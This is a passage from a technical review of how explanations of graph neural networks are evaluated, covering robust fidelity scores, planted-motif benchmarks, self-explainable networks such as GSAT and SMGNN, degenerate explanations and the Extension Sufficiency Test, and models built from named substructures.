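Zheng and colleagues keep the altered graphs closer to the originals. Their robust Fid+ deletes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁, and their robust Fid− keeps the whole explanation but deletes each edge outside it with probability 1 − α₂. They used α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9, so each test deletes about a tenth of the edges it can delete, and they averaged over 50 random samples. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the ordinary scores, while α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 leaves the graph intact and measures nothing.

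Their proof that the robust scores rank explanations correctly assumes that a fixed pattern determines each class. It also assumes that the network agrees with the best possible classifier with probability

(1 / (d + 1))^δ

where d is the number of edges by which a graph differs from the nearest typical graph, and δ is a small constant. With δ = 0.1, the agreement is 93% at a distance of one edge and 79% at ten. Only the number of edges counts in this formula. In a real molecule, deleting a bond in a ring may confuse a network much more than deleting one at the end of a chain.

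To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues took the known pattern in each graph, removed some of its edges and added unrelated ones. They then checked whether Fid+ fell as the explanation moved further from the pattern. A rank correlation of −1 means that Fid+ always fell as this distance grew.

| Dataset | Network | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Graph convolutional network | −0.19 | −1.00 |
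| MUTAG | GIN | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | Graph convolutional network | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Cycles | Graph convolutional network | 0.23 | −0.99 |
| Tree-Grid | GIN | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The robust score is clearly better in several of these cases. However, each correlation compares explanations with the same share of added edges, so the test provides little evidence about whether the score penalises useless edges, and Azzolin and colleagues prove that it does not. On Tree-Grid, both scores were higher for worse explanations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this task. If so, the scores may correctly reflect that this network does not depend on the planted grid, and the grid may be the wrong standard.

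Small deletions can also miss causes when any one of them is enough for the prediction. For example, a network might output 1 if at least one nitro group has both of its N–O bonds. In 1,3-dinitrobenzene, deleting both groups changes the output from 1 to 0, so an explanation with all four N–O bonds has a Fid+ of 1. With α₁ = 0.1, each group loses at least one bond 19% of the time, but both do so only 3.6% of the time, so the robust score is 0.036. If the network instead output 1 only when both groups were intact, the score would be 0.34. The explanation is correct for both networks, so these scores cannot be compared between models without knowing how the causes combine.

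Another approach, used in *GInX-Eval* (2023), is to remove edges and then fine-tune the network on the reduced graphs, so that it has been trained on graphs like the ones used to test it. The paper compares 12 explainers on six datasets against three baselines: random scores, the expected explanation, and an inverted version that gives the expected edges the lowest scores. An explainer that does no better than random has found nothing useful. But fine-tuning changes the network, so the result may reflect what the new network can learn from the remaining edges rather than what the original one used.

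### Planted motifs

Collecting a network's true explanation is impossible, and *Zorro* (2021) compares it to asking the network what it was thinking. Many benchmarks get around this by planting a pattern, called a motif, in artificial graphs and using it to assign the labels. An explainer scores well if it ranks the motif's edges above the others. This score measures plausibility, because it compares the explanation with what the dataset's designer, rather than an expert, would expect. It measures faithfulness only if the trained network uses the whole motif and nothing else.

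Faber and colleagues made this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) and released three benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that on some benchmarks even a random node or edge recovers the expected answer. In its tests, eight leading explainers failed when the planted explanation was large.

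The house motif shows how much the choice of standard matters. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did its square or its triangle alone. If a network needs only the triangle, a perfect explanation contains three of the house's six edges, so its plausibility is only 0.5 when the whole house is the expected answer. The proposed remedy is to find the smallest pattern that reliably produces the prediction in each trained network and use it as the standard.

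*QGShap* points out that a house in BA-2Motifs is the other class's five-node cycle with one extra edge. A network could therefore separate the classes by detecting signs of that edge. An explanation that marked only this edge would have a plausibility of 1/6, even if it described the network exactly.

The same doubt affects attempts to validate one score against another. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports that its combined score for necessity and sufficiency agrees closely with planted explanations on three datasets. This agreement supports the score if the networks relied on the planted patterns, but would count against it if they used something else.

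Planted motifs are still useful when the experimenter first checks that the network relies on them, as Proszewska and colleagues did by replacing boron with carbon. After such a check, an explanation that leaves out the boron is wrong.

### Current benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2026 are designed to avoid relying on a single score. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* uses ten measures: two compare explanations with known answers, five test explanations of single predictions, and three test explanations of the whole model. It turns every explanation into an induced subgraph so that different kinds of network can be compared. It leaves out sparsity, the usual measure for rewarding small explanations, because a small explanation may omit features that matter.

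Several of its measures check whether an explanation stays the same after small changes to the graph or a new random start. Stability is desirable, but it cannot show that an explanation is faithful to the model, because a program that marks every nitro group without using the network would also be perfectly stable across random starts.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests whether explanations agree with the model and deliberately does not test whether they agree with expert knowledge. Its new measures, Pertinence and Effective Compactness, turned out to be closely related to existing fidelity scores. Every explainer tested had to score features and edges together, and to work for both classification and numerical prediction on nodes and edges. Methods that return only a subgraph or a set of walks do not meet these requirements, so the benchmark cannot show how they compare with the rest.

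### Training a new network on the explanation

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, take the opposite approach and ask whether an explanation identifies the real cause of the label. A real cause should remain predictive when other properties of the data change, so a network trained to focus on it should perform better on unfamiliar graphs. Their test works as follows:

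1. Sort a dataset by some property, such as molecular weight, and divide it into four parts.
2. Train a network on one part and run an explainer on it.
3. Keep the top 30% of nodes in each graph, find the connected subgraph that occurs most often among them, and mark its occurrences.
4. Train a new network with a penalty whenever its output is sensitive to unmarked nodes.
5. Compare its accuracy on the other parts with that of an ordinary network.

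The Explanation-Generalization Score is

EGS = (accuracy with explanations − ordinary accuracy) / ordinary accuracy × 100%

For example, an increase in balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84 gives a score of 5%. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks of four types on four datasets. Two datasets contained 750 artificial graphs each, in which triangles or pentagons determined the label. The third contained 4,592 molecules labelled for mutagenicity, and the fourth contained 1,946 molecules labelled by whether they contain both fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen). The eight explainers were GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GraphMask (which masks messages between nodes) and five gradient-based methods.

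Training on the correct substructures improved the accuracy of GAT, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, in all 32 comparisons in the main table. The gains ranged from 0.01% to 10.58%. Gains were less consistent for other networks, and GIN became less accurate on two parts of the fluorine dataset even when trained on the correct substructures.

On the mutagenicity data, most explainers improved accuracy, but by much less than the expert annotations did. One gradient method, Input × Gradient, reduced accuracy on two of the four parts. On the triangle data, many explainers scored exactly zero. The most common subgraph in their explanations was often a path of three nodes. Such paths occur almost everywhere, so step 3 marked every node and the penalty had no effect. These zeros mainly result from how the test extracts a pattern, and an explainer could score zero even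 if its original node scores were informative.

The size of the gains is also uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report the best result from the three other parts of the data. If the training had no effect and each result were equally likely to be slightly positive or slightly negative, the best of three independent results would still be positive seven times out of eight. The average over the three parts would be more informative.

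Even with that change, the score could not replace a test of faithfulness. A faithful explanation of the networks that had learned the purple and cyan nodes would get a low score, because a new network trained to focus on those nodes would fail on graphs without them. An explainer that marked the real pattern would get a high score but hide the networks' reliance on the shortcut. EGS may help a chemist looking for causes of mutagenicity, but someone auditing a network before its release needs a test that uses that network's own output.

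## Networks that produce their own explanations

A self-explainable network produces an explanation as part of making its prediction. Its extractor selects a subgraph R of the input graph G, and its classifier predicts the label from R. The user receives R with the prediction and does not need a post-hoc explainer, which has to reconstruct what a trained network depended on, usually by altering the graph.

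### An extractor followed by a classifier

Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, describe a typical implementation:

1. A message-passing network computes a vector for every node of G.
2. A small neural network takes the vectors of an edge's two nodes and returns a score p between 0 and 1.
3. The message-passing network runs again and multiplies each edge's messages by that edge's score.
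4. A readout combines the new node vectors, and a classifier turns the result into a prediction.

PGExplainer also scores an edge from the vectors of its two nodes, but it learns to do so after the network has been trained, whereas a self-explainable network learns the scores and the classifier together. The explanation consists of the edges whose scores exceed a threshold, or a fixed share of the edges with the highest scores.

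If training rewarded only correct predictions, the extractor could give every edge a score of 1, and the explanation would be the whole graph. Most designs therefore add a penalty. Let L be the ordinary classification loss and |E| the number of edges. A network called GISST minimises

L + (λ₁ / |E|) Σ p + (λ₂ / |E|) Σ H(p)

where the sums run over the edges and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The sum of the scores keeps the explanation small. The entropy H(p) is zero only at 0 and 1, so it pushes each score towards one of those values.

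GSAT, the network from the faithfulness tests in the previous section, uses a different penalty based on the information bottleneck. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) describes this idea as a search for a subgraph that shares as much information as possible with the label and as little as possible with the input graph. In symbols, the network should maximise

I(R; Y) − β I(R; G)

where I is mutual information, Y is the label, and β sets the balance. Computing these quantities exactly is impractical. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) introduced GSAT, which minimises a substitute:

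L + λ Σ [p log(p / r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − r))]

During training, GSAT includes each edge at random with probability p, which serves as the edge's score. The penalty is zero when p equals a fixed number r. With r = 0.5, an edge with no penalty is missing half of the time, so the classifier cannot rely on it. Suppose a correct prediction requires both N–O bonds of a nitro group. If both have p = 0.5, they are present together only a quarter of the time, so training raises their scores towards 1 to reduce the resulting errors. At p = 1, each bond adds a penalty of λ log 2, or about 0.69λ. Irrelevant edges stay near 0.5 instead of falling to 0, so a medium score can mean that an edge does not matter.

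### What the design can guarantee

The best argument for self-explainable networks is that the classifier receives only the selected subgraph. If the extractor selects a nitro group and the classifier predicts "mutagenic", the classifier did not use the rest of the molecule. Testing the nitro group alone is also fairer here than in an ordinary network, because the classifier was trained on such subgraphs. According to the paper that introduced GSAT, the method does not assume explanations are small or connected, so it can mark two separate nitro groups.

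The GSAT paper reports that building explanations into the network does not reduce accuracy. But Deng and Shen, in *Self-Interpretable Graph Learning with Sufficient and Necessary Explanations*, write that earlier self-explaining networks predict less well than ordinary ones, and they attribute this to explanations that are not both sufficient and necessary.

Common implementations also weaken the guarantee. After training, GSAT uses the scores directly instead of sampling, so an edge with a score of 0.5 still sends messages at half strength. Masking edges leaves every node in the readout, so a boron atom could affect the prediction even if all its bonds had a score of 0. CAL, a network that tries to separate causes from correlates, makes its final prediction from the full graph, so the argument does not apply to it. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues,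 2023) checked several networks against different measures of faithfulness and found limitations in both the networks and the measures.

Even a perfect implementation restricts only the classifier. The extractor processes the whole graph before it selects anything.

### The smallest subgraph that keeps the label

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) call R a trivial explanation if it gets the same prediction as G and no smaller subgraph of G does. They prove that the total GISST and GSAT losses are lowest exactly when R is a trivial explanation, assuming that the network always predicts correctly and that every edge is either fully selected or fully unselected. Under these assumptions, the classification loss L is as low as it can be, and the remaining penalty is λ₁|R| / |E| for GISST and λ|R| log(1 / r) for GSAT, where |R| is the number of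 selected edges. Both penalties grow with every selected edge.

Such an explanation may reveal little about the classifier. Suppose one classifier outputs "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and another outputs "yes" if every node has an edge. Both output "yes" for a triangle and for a single edge with its two nodes, and "no" for a single node. Each edge of the triangle is therefore a trivial explanation for either classifier. The same reasoning applies to every graph on which the two agree, so collecting explanations from many such graphs does not distinguish the classifiers either.

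The classifiers give different outputs for sodium acetate because the sodium atom has no bonds in the usual graph of this salt. The classifier that requires an edge at every node outputs "no", and a chemist would expect the sodium to be the explanation. But any atom taken alone has no bonds, so one of the carbons is an equally good trivial explanation.

The theorem describes the lowest possible loss, which a real network may not reach. For example, all three edges of an unlabelled triangle join nodes with identical vectors, so a message-passing extractor gives them the same score and cannot select just one.

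The result is more favourable when the label depends on whether a pattern is present. If a classifier outputs "yes" exactly when a molecule contains a nitro group, the smallest subgraph that preserves a "yes" is one nitro group. Adding back other parts of the molecule cannot change the output, because the group is still there. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the same holds for the positive outputs of every classifier that checks only whether nodes with certain features and connections exist. Many explanation benchmarks and some practical chemical tasks have this form.

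Explanations of negative predictions are less informative. In a molecule without a nitro group, any single atom is a trivial explanation, but a network that has to select something will still highlight part of the molecule.

### Prime implicant explanations

A stricter definition asks what happens when other parts of the graph return. R is a prime implicant explanation if it meets two conditions:

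- Every subgraph of G that contains R gets the same prediction as G.
- No smaller part of R has this property.

For a triangle, this definition distinguishes the two classifiers above. One edge is enough to guarantee that some edge exists, but not that every node has one, because adding the third node without its edges changes the answer. The classifier that checks every node needs two edges, which together reach all three nodes.

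The difference also matters in chemistry. Suppose a network predicts "mutagenic" exactly when a molecule has a nitro group and no sulfonamide. It predicts "not mutagenic" for a molecule that has both groups. Any single atom of that molecule is a trivial explanation, since the atom alone gets the same prediction. But adding the nitro group to that atom changes the prediction, so the atom is not a prime implicant. The sulfonamide is one, because every part of the molecule that contains it gets the same prediction, and none of its fragments can guarantee this. A chemist would probably also give the sulfonamide as the explanation.

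Prime implicants are very informative; in propositional logic, the full set is enough to reconstruct the formula they explain. But the computation needed to find them generally grows exponentially. Directly checking that the two N–O bonds suffice in a molecule with 30 bonds would mean trying every combination of the other 28, about 268 million graphs. The explanations can also be large. For the classifier that requires an edge at every node, a prime implicant in a 30-atom molecule has at least 15 bonds. Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose a different remedy, Dual-Channel networks, which combine a self-explainable network with a simple rule learner.

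They also show that a trivial explanation can have a faithfulness score of zero. If either nitro group in 1,3-dinitrobenzene is enough for the prediction, one group is a trivial explanation, but its necessity is zero because the other group preserves the prediction. The explanation is still correct, but it includes only one of two possible causes.

### Explanations that only encode the label

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* identifies a worse failure. The extractor processes the whole graph, so it can determine the label itself and pass it to the classifier through the nodes it selects.

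The paper illustrates this with an artificial dataset. Each graph contains randomly connected red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node, both unconnected. The class is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones. An extractor can select the green node when there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier then only has to map green to "negative" and violet to "positive".

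| Red nodes | Blue nodes | Selected node | Prediction | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Green | Negative | Negative |
| 3 | 5 | Violet | Positive | Positive |
| 4 | 4 | Green | Negative | Negative |

Every prediction is correct, but every explanation leaves out the nodes that determined the prediction. The green and violet nodes occur in all the graphs, so a model that relied on them alone could only guess. The paper calls such explanations degenerate. The classifier sees only the selected node, as designed, but the extractor has already made the decision.

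The training loss does not rule this out. No other solution has a lower loss, because the predictions are perfect and one node is the smallest non-empty explanation. The paper proves this for GSAT, CAL, two related networks and SMGNN, a network from Azzolin and colleagues that penalises the size of the explanation. Another network could swap the roles of green and violet and do equally well, so two models with perfect predictions could give opposite explanations for the same graph.

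A single blue node would give the same loss on a positive graph. It would at least point to a relevant colour, but it would not show that the class depends on a majority. In a graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, any four blue nodes form a prime implicant, because the three red nodes could tie with only three blue ones.

Messages never reach an isolated node, so in this dataset the extractor also needs some information about the whole graph. This is less of an obstacle with molecules, since each atom receives messages from the atoms around it. In principle, an extractor could mark a carbon atom in every mutagenic molecule and a hydrogen atom in every non-mutagenic one.

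### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Some common tests fail to detect the problem with the green node explanation. In the graph with five red and three blue nodes, Fid− deletes everything except the green node. That leaves no red or blue nodes, so the extractor selects green again and the prediction stays the same. Deleting random edges does not change the prediction either, because the class depends only on the number of nodes of each colour.

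The paper's Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) keeps the explanation and puts back different parts of the original graph:

EST(R, G) = the largest change in the prediction over all graphs G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

In the example, G′ could contain the green and violet nodes, one red node and all three blue ones. The extractor now selects the violet node and the prediction changes, so the test rejects the green node as an explanation.

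Trying every G′ would check exactly the condition that a prime implicant must meet when other parts of the graph are restored. That would take too long, so the method tests a limited number of graphs, 50 per explanation in the comparison with older scores, and rejects an explanation if any of them changes the predicted class.

This rule can also reject correct explanations, because the altered graphs may look unlike the training data. If each altered graph has an independent 1% chance of changing the prediction for this reason, a correct explanation has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of at least one change in 50 attempts. The rejection rate is therefore not the share of explanations that are false. Such errors were accepted because approving a false explanation was considered worse.

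Another limitation of EST is that it can detect missing evidence but not irrelevant parts. The whole graph always passes, because the only graph that contains it is the graph itself.

### Degenerate explanations after ordinary training

The researchers then trained several networks with their usual losses and adjusted the settings to encourage small explanations. Besides the coloured nodes and MUTAG, they used images of handwritten digits, with image patches as nodes, and sentences, with words as nodes.

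| Data | Network | Accuracy | Explanations rejected by EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% |

The individual explanations also make the high rejection rates more convincing. SMGNN highlighted the green and violet nodes and, on the digits, the background. On MUTAG, both networks often marked single atoms that barely separate the classes instead of recognisable chemical groups.

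The low rates have different causes. GSAT found the patches that formed the digits, and SMGNN marked emotional words in the sentences. GSAT's perfect result on the sentences is uninformative because it returned the entire graph as the explanation. Still, its 2.4% rate on the digits shows that putting back parts of a graph does not always produce a false alarm.

These results do not show how often degenerate explanations occur in normal use, because the authors deliberately encouraged small ones. The rates also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points for SMGNN on the coloured nodes. They also depend heavily on the settings, as with DIR, a network that keeps a fixed share of the nodes. When the authors reduced that share from 50% to 1% on the coloured nodes, DIR stayed 98% accurate, but EST rejected 70% of its explanations.

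The paper also shows that someone who controls a network's training can plant misleading explanations with little or no loss of accuracy, so users should not rely on a provider's explanations without an independent audit.

### Redundant edges and different training runs

If the penalty is too weak, however, the extractor can give high scores to edges that the prediction does not need, and these extra edges differ from run to run. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that this redundancy is why networks trained with different random seeds give inconsistent explanations.

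A stronger penalty does not always solve the problem, partly because graphs in the same dataset differ. With hydrogens left out, a nitro group accounts for two of the three bonds in nitromethane but only a small share of the bonds in a large drug molecule. A penalty strong enough to remove every unnecessary bond from the drug may also remove necessary ones from nitromethane. Researchers also tend to set the penalty's strength by its effect on accuracy, which can lead them to choose a weak penalty because extra edges often do little harm to accuracy.

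Tai, Liu and colleagues report results for *Mutagenicity* that show how much the designs differ. GAT uses the weights it learns for each node's neighbours as its explanation and has no penalty for size. AUC measures how well the edge scores rank the expected edges above the others, and Fid− here is the share of predicted classes that change.

| Network | Penalty | Average edge score | AUC | Fid− |
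|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | None | 88.7% | 91.7 | 0.4% |
| GSAT | Information bottleneck | 44.4% | 99.0 | 1.1% |
| SMGNN | Size | 20.5% | 98.1 | 1.7% |

GAT has the best Fid− but the worst AUC. Its explanation keeps most of the molecule, so removing the rest is unlikely to change the prediction much. Judging these networks by Fid− alone would favour the explanation least informative to a chemist.

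The 2025 paper concludes that redundancy is hard to eliminate and recommends combining the explanations of several independently trained networks. Edges necessary for every network's prediction should score high each time, while chance additions should partly cancel out. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as a single network. Combining the explanations may also hide a real difference between the networks. For example, if one relies on chlorine and four rely on a nitro group, the combined explanation describes none of them exactly.

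### Applying a network to its own explanation

Redundancy also appears within a single network. If the extractor selects R from a molecule and the user enters R as a new graph, the extractor may drop some of the edges it chose or raise the scores of others. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call an explanation self-consistent if it stays the same when it is re-entered this way. They found that the changes mostly affect edges outside the expected explanation, while the expected edges keep stable scores.

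They argue that a faithful explanation must be self-consistent, because the network should select the part that determines the prediction again on a second pass. This does not strictly follow, since a network might drop an unnecessary C–C bond on the second pass and still make the same prediction. Self-consistency is better understood as a sign that the explanation contains few arbitrary edges.

According to Tai, Liu and colleagues, the scores change even though the network's parameters do not, because the extractor calculates each score from node vectors and masking weakens the messages used to compute those vectors. They suggest that important edges have features that keep their scores high in any surroundings, that some other edges have features that keep their scores low, and that the scores of the rest depend mainly on their neighbours.

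To test this idea, they measured whether an edge's score changed more when the scores of neighbouring edges changed more. With a weak size penalty, this relationship was stronger for unimportant edges than for important ones. As the penalty increased, the relationship also strengthened for important edges, and accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81%. The pattern fits the hypothesis but, as the authors acknowledge, does not prove it. Neighbouring edges share a node whose vector is used to compute both scores, so some correlation would arise anyway.

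There are two ways to use these changes. Tai and colleagues first train a network normally, then freeze its message-passing layers and continue training the extractor and classifier with the additional loss

|R₁ − R₂|

where R₁ and R₂ are the edge scores from the first and second passes. In an example with five independently trained networks, this made the explanations more alike and closer to the expected one.

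Self-Denoising, the method from Tai, Liu and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged and corrects each score after the second pass:

new score = max(0, (1 − η|p₁ − p₂|) × p₁)

For example, suppose a C–C bond scores 0.9 on the first pass and 0.3 on the second, while an N–O bond scores 0.8 both times. With η = 1, the C–C bond's score falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the N–O bond's stays at 0.8, so the N–O bond now ranks first. Any η above about 0.19 would reverse the order, but a very large η can suppress important edges whose scores vary slightly.

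Tai, Liu and colleagues compared both remedies on molecules in which the expected explanation is a benzene ring. The table gives the AUC against the expected edges.

| Network | Original | Self-Denoising | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 83.5 | 87.4 | 85.1 |
| CAL | 77.6 | 79.1 | 88.7 |
| SMGNN | 84.4 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| GSAT | 90.7 | 92.2 | 92.8 |

Self-Denoising raised the AUC in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets in the main experiment. It needs only 4–6% more computing time. Combining it with an ensemble improved the results further. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) uses a similar approach that feeds the explanation back several times, and also offers a version with additional training.

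These gains are mainly evidence of plausibility, since AUC measures how well the explanation matches an expected answer. Tai, Liu and colleagues note that earlier work checked these expected answers against what such networks use, which makes the comparison more informative. The effect on Fid− was mixed. For GAT on *Mutagenicity*, Self-Denoising raised Fid− from 0.4% to 1.2%, at least partly because the corrected explanation kept less of the molecule.

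Consistency alone is a poor training goal, because an extractor that always selects every edge is perfectly consistent. When GAT was trained with the additional loss but no size penalty, its average edge score on *Mutagenicity* rose to 99.99%, so Fid− fell to 0. But the AUC dropped from 91.7 to 81.8, because the scores no longer separated important edges from unimportant ones. Adding a size penalty raised the AUC to 98.3 and reduced the average score to 9.6%, while accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.2%.

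However, neither a size penalty nor consistency rules out degenerate explanations. In the coloured graphs, an extractor that receives only the green node finds no red or blue nodes and selects green again. This explanation is small and fully consistent, so Self-Denoising would leave it unchanged, even though the green node had no influence on the class.

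## Models built from named substructures

A self-explainable network can select any part of a graph as its explanation, including a node that has no influence on the class. A stricter design computes the prediction from substructures that a person can name. Such a model is easy to interpret if the names match what it computes and its final score splits into one term per substructure. Many designs meet only one of these conditions, and some are less accurate.

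### Contrast subgraphs in brain networks

The two readable features in the autism study are edge counts inside contrast subgraphs. Lanciano and colleagues define a contrast subgraph as a set of nodes with many edges among them in one class and few in the other. Let w_A(u, v) be the share of graphs in class A that have an edge between nodes u and v, and w_B(u, v) the share in class B. The method looks for the set S that maximises

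δ(S) = Σ [w_A(u, v) − w_B(u, v) − α]

where the sum runs over all pairs of nodes in S. The constant α is a charge for every pair, so a larger α gives a smaller set. For example, suppose every edge among three nodes is always present in class A and always absent in class B. With α = 0.8, these nodes score 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A fourth node adds two more such edges and one edge that both classes always have, which lowers the score to 5 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.2. With α = 0.5, the fourth node raises the score from 1.5 to 2. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but an approximate search takes less than 30 seconds on the brain data.

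All 101 children's graphs have the same 116 brain regions, and an edge joins two regions if the correlation between their activity is in the top 20%. The two groups have almost the same average number of edges at each region, and no single edge differs much between them. The difference becomes visible only when the method adds up many small differences within a set of regions.

One resulting rule is that a child with more than 62 edges among 15 particular brain regions probably has autism. Those regions form 105 pairs, and at the overall rate of 20%, about 21 of the pairs would have an edge. The edges mostly connect the striatum with the limbic cortex, where an earlier study found unusually strong connections in autistic children.

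The count behind this rule is a weighted sum over all 6,670 possible edges, where the 105 inside the set have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. It therefore splits exactly into contributions from individual edges, and each edge present inside the set adds one. The equal weights were chosen by design, so they are not evidence that all 105 connections matter equally.

For classification, Lanciano and colleagues used a smaller pair of sets, with seven and six regions, which gave 86% accuracy on the children but only 63% on a larger group of 838 males. On that larger group, graph2vec reached 56%, and the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which also ignores the identity of the regions, reached 50%, no better than guessing. The 86% may be too high, because the two sets pictured in the paper were computed from the whole children's dataset. If the classifier used those same sets, the regions were chosen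 partly from the test children's data.

The method also requires every graph to have the same nodes. This holds for brain graphs, where region 7 is the same part of the brain in every child, but not for molecules, where atom 7 has no common meaning.

### Hidden graphs that only supply walk counts

In *Random Walk Graph Neural Networks*, Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis include small "hidden graphs" among the network's parameters and adjust their edge weights during training. The network compares each input graph with each hidden graph by counting pairs of walks with p steps, one walk in each graph. A user can draw the trained hidden graphs, but an ordinary neural network turns the counts into a prediction, so the score generally cannot be separated into a contribution from each hidden graph.

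In a test with planted motifs, the drawings of the hidden graphs partly resembled the motifs. For example, when the motif was four connected triangles, the two hidden graphs shown each contained two triangles. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis therefore call the model highly interpretable.

The formula gives a reason to doubt this. These test graphs had no node labels, so every walk in G pairs with every walk of the same length in H, and the number of pairs is

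k_p(G, H) = W_p(G) × W_p(H)

where W_p is the number of walks with p steps. Each hidden graph affects the prediction only through W_p(H). Two separate triangles and a ring of six have the same walk counts, so swapping one for the other would not change any prediction. The triangles in the drawing are therefore no evidence that the network looks for triangles. Adding more hidden graphs does not help, since each of them only rescales the same walk counts of G.

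Node labels make the comparison more specific, but the labelled version compares only the two ends of each walk. Like the shortest-path kernel, it does not take into account the atom between the two oxygens of a nitro or carboxyl group. Message-passing layers placed before the comparison could add information about that atom, but the hidden graph alone would no longer show what the model compares.

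Longer walks may not matter much in practice. The version that uses only one-step walks was the most accurate of the three on five of ten real datasets. That version treats a hidden graph as a collection of edges, so the graph's larger shape has no effect.

### Does the network use the mask in the picture?

Cosmo, Bronstein and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Kernel Neural Networks*, apply a similar idea to the surroundings of each node. Their network works as follows:

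1. For every node, take the subgraph of all nodes within r steps.
2. Compare it with each of several small graphs, called structural masks, using a graph kernel.
3. Add up each mask's responses over all the nodes.
4. Pass the totals to a small neural network, which predicts the class.

A mask has at most six or eight nodes, and each of its edges is either present or absent. Training makes random edits to the mask, such as removing an edge or changing a label, and keeps those that do not raise the estimated loss. Unlike message passing, this design can distinguish two triangles from a ring of six nodes, because the subgraph around a node includes any edge between its neighbours.

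In tests with planted motifs, the masks with the strongest responses matched the motifs except for a few missing or misplaced edges, and they responded most strongly where the motifs occurred. This is better evidence than resemblance alone, but a strong response does not show that the final layers use that response.

Cosmo and colleagues tested whether their model depends on a given mask on MUTAG by setting that mask's responses to zero and measuring how much the loss rose. A large rise shows that the final layers depend on the mask. A small rise is harder to interpret, because another mask may supply the same information. They had noticed that different masks can respond alike, so they added a training penalty to discourage it.

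The test does not show what the response measures. The main experiments used the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which uses only a mask's colour counts. Two different masks with six unlabelled nodes can therefore give the same response. In one, three edges join two triangles into a prism. In the other, each of three nodes has an edge to each of the remaining three, so there are no triangles. Every node in both masks has three neighbours, so the colour counts are identical and both masks give the same response to every subgraph. If the picture shows the prism, a reader cannot conclude that its triangles matter.

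### Scores that add up over paths

Local Relational Pooling replaces the sum over neighbours with short paths. Chen, Chen and Bruna, in *Learning the Relevant Substructures for Tasks on Graph Data*, use a version that lists paths from every node and passes each one to a neural network f. The input includes all edges between the nodes on the path, so f can detect whether three nodes form a triangle. With one layer, the model's output is

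F(G) = (1 / |V|) Σ (1 / |Sᵢ|) Σ f(p)

where |V| is the number of nodes, Sᵢ is the set of paths from node i, and the sums run over all nodes i and all paths p in Sᵢ. The score splits exactly over the paths. Grouping paths that cover the same atoms locates a substructure in one molecule, and grouping paths whose atoms form the same small graph ranks patterns across the dataset.

With paths of up to six atoms, the model reached 90.0% accuracy on MUTAG, compared with 89.4% for GIN. Across ten trained models, the ring of six carbons had the best average rank in one class, at 1.9. In the other class, a path of six carbons had the best average rank, at 2.0, followed by the nitro group at 3.9.

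These ranks show what drives a prediction less directly than the formula suggests. Every molecule in MUTAG contains a nitro group, so the group's high rank cannot mean that its presence separates the classes. The ranking also sums f(p) without the averaging in the formula. In the model, a path from an atom with two paths counts five times as much as a path from an atom with ten, but the ranking treats them equally. Because many paths overlap, the split of credit between them can be as arbitrary as the split between redundant fingerprint features.

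Ego-CNN also avoids the sum over neighbours that mixes their vectors together in a message-passing network. Tzeng and Wu designed it to find the exact structures behind a prediction, even large ones. Each layer places the vectors of a node and up to K neighbours in a fixed order and gives every position its own weights, so a user can trace a strong response back through the layers to particular atoms.

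Tzeng and Wu trained Ego-CNN to distinguish alcohols from alkanes, which lack the oxygen–hydrogen group found in alcohols. In the examples shown, tracing marked exactly this group, even in a molecule with 82 carbons. This check is useful but easy, because the group is the only difference between the classes. In a harder task, the network had to decide whether a side branch sits in the middle of a carbon chain. Tracing marked roughly symmetrical stretches on both sides of the branch, which suggests that the network compared their lengths.

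Ego-CNN marks atoms, but the user has to name the pattern they form. Its score cannot be split into a contribution from each pattern, because further nonlinear layers follow. To find the atoms, the method traces back from an attention layer that scores the importance of each neighbourhood. Users can train this layer after the original model, together with a new linear classifier, but the scores then describe the new classifier, and the original one may rely on different neighbourhoods.

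### One weight for each family of patterns

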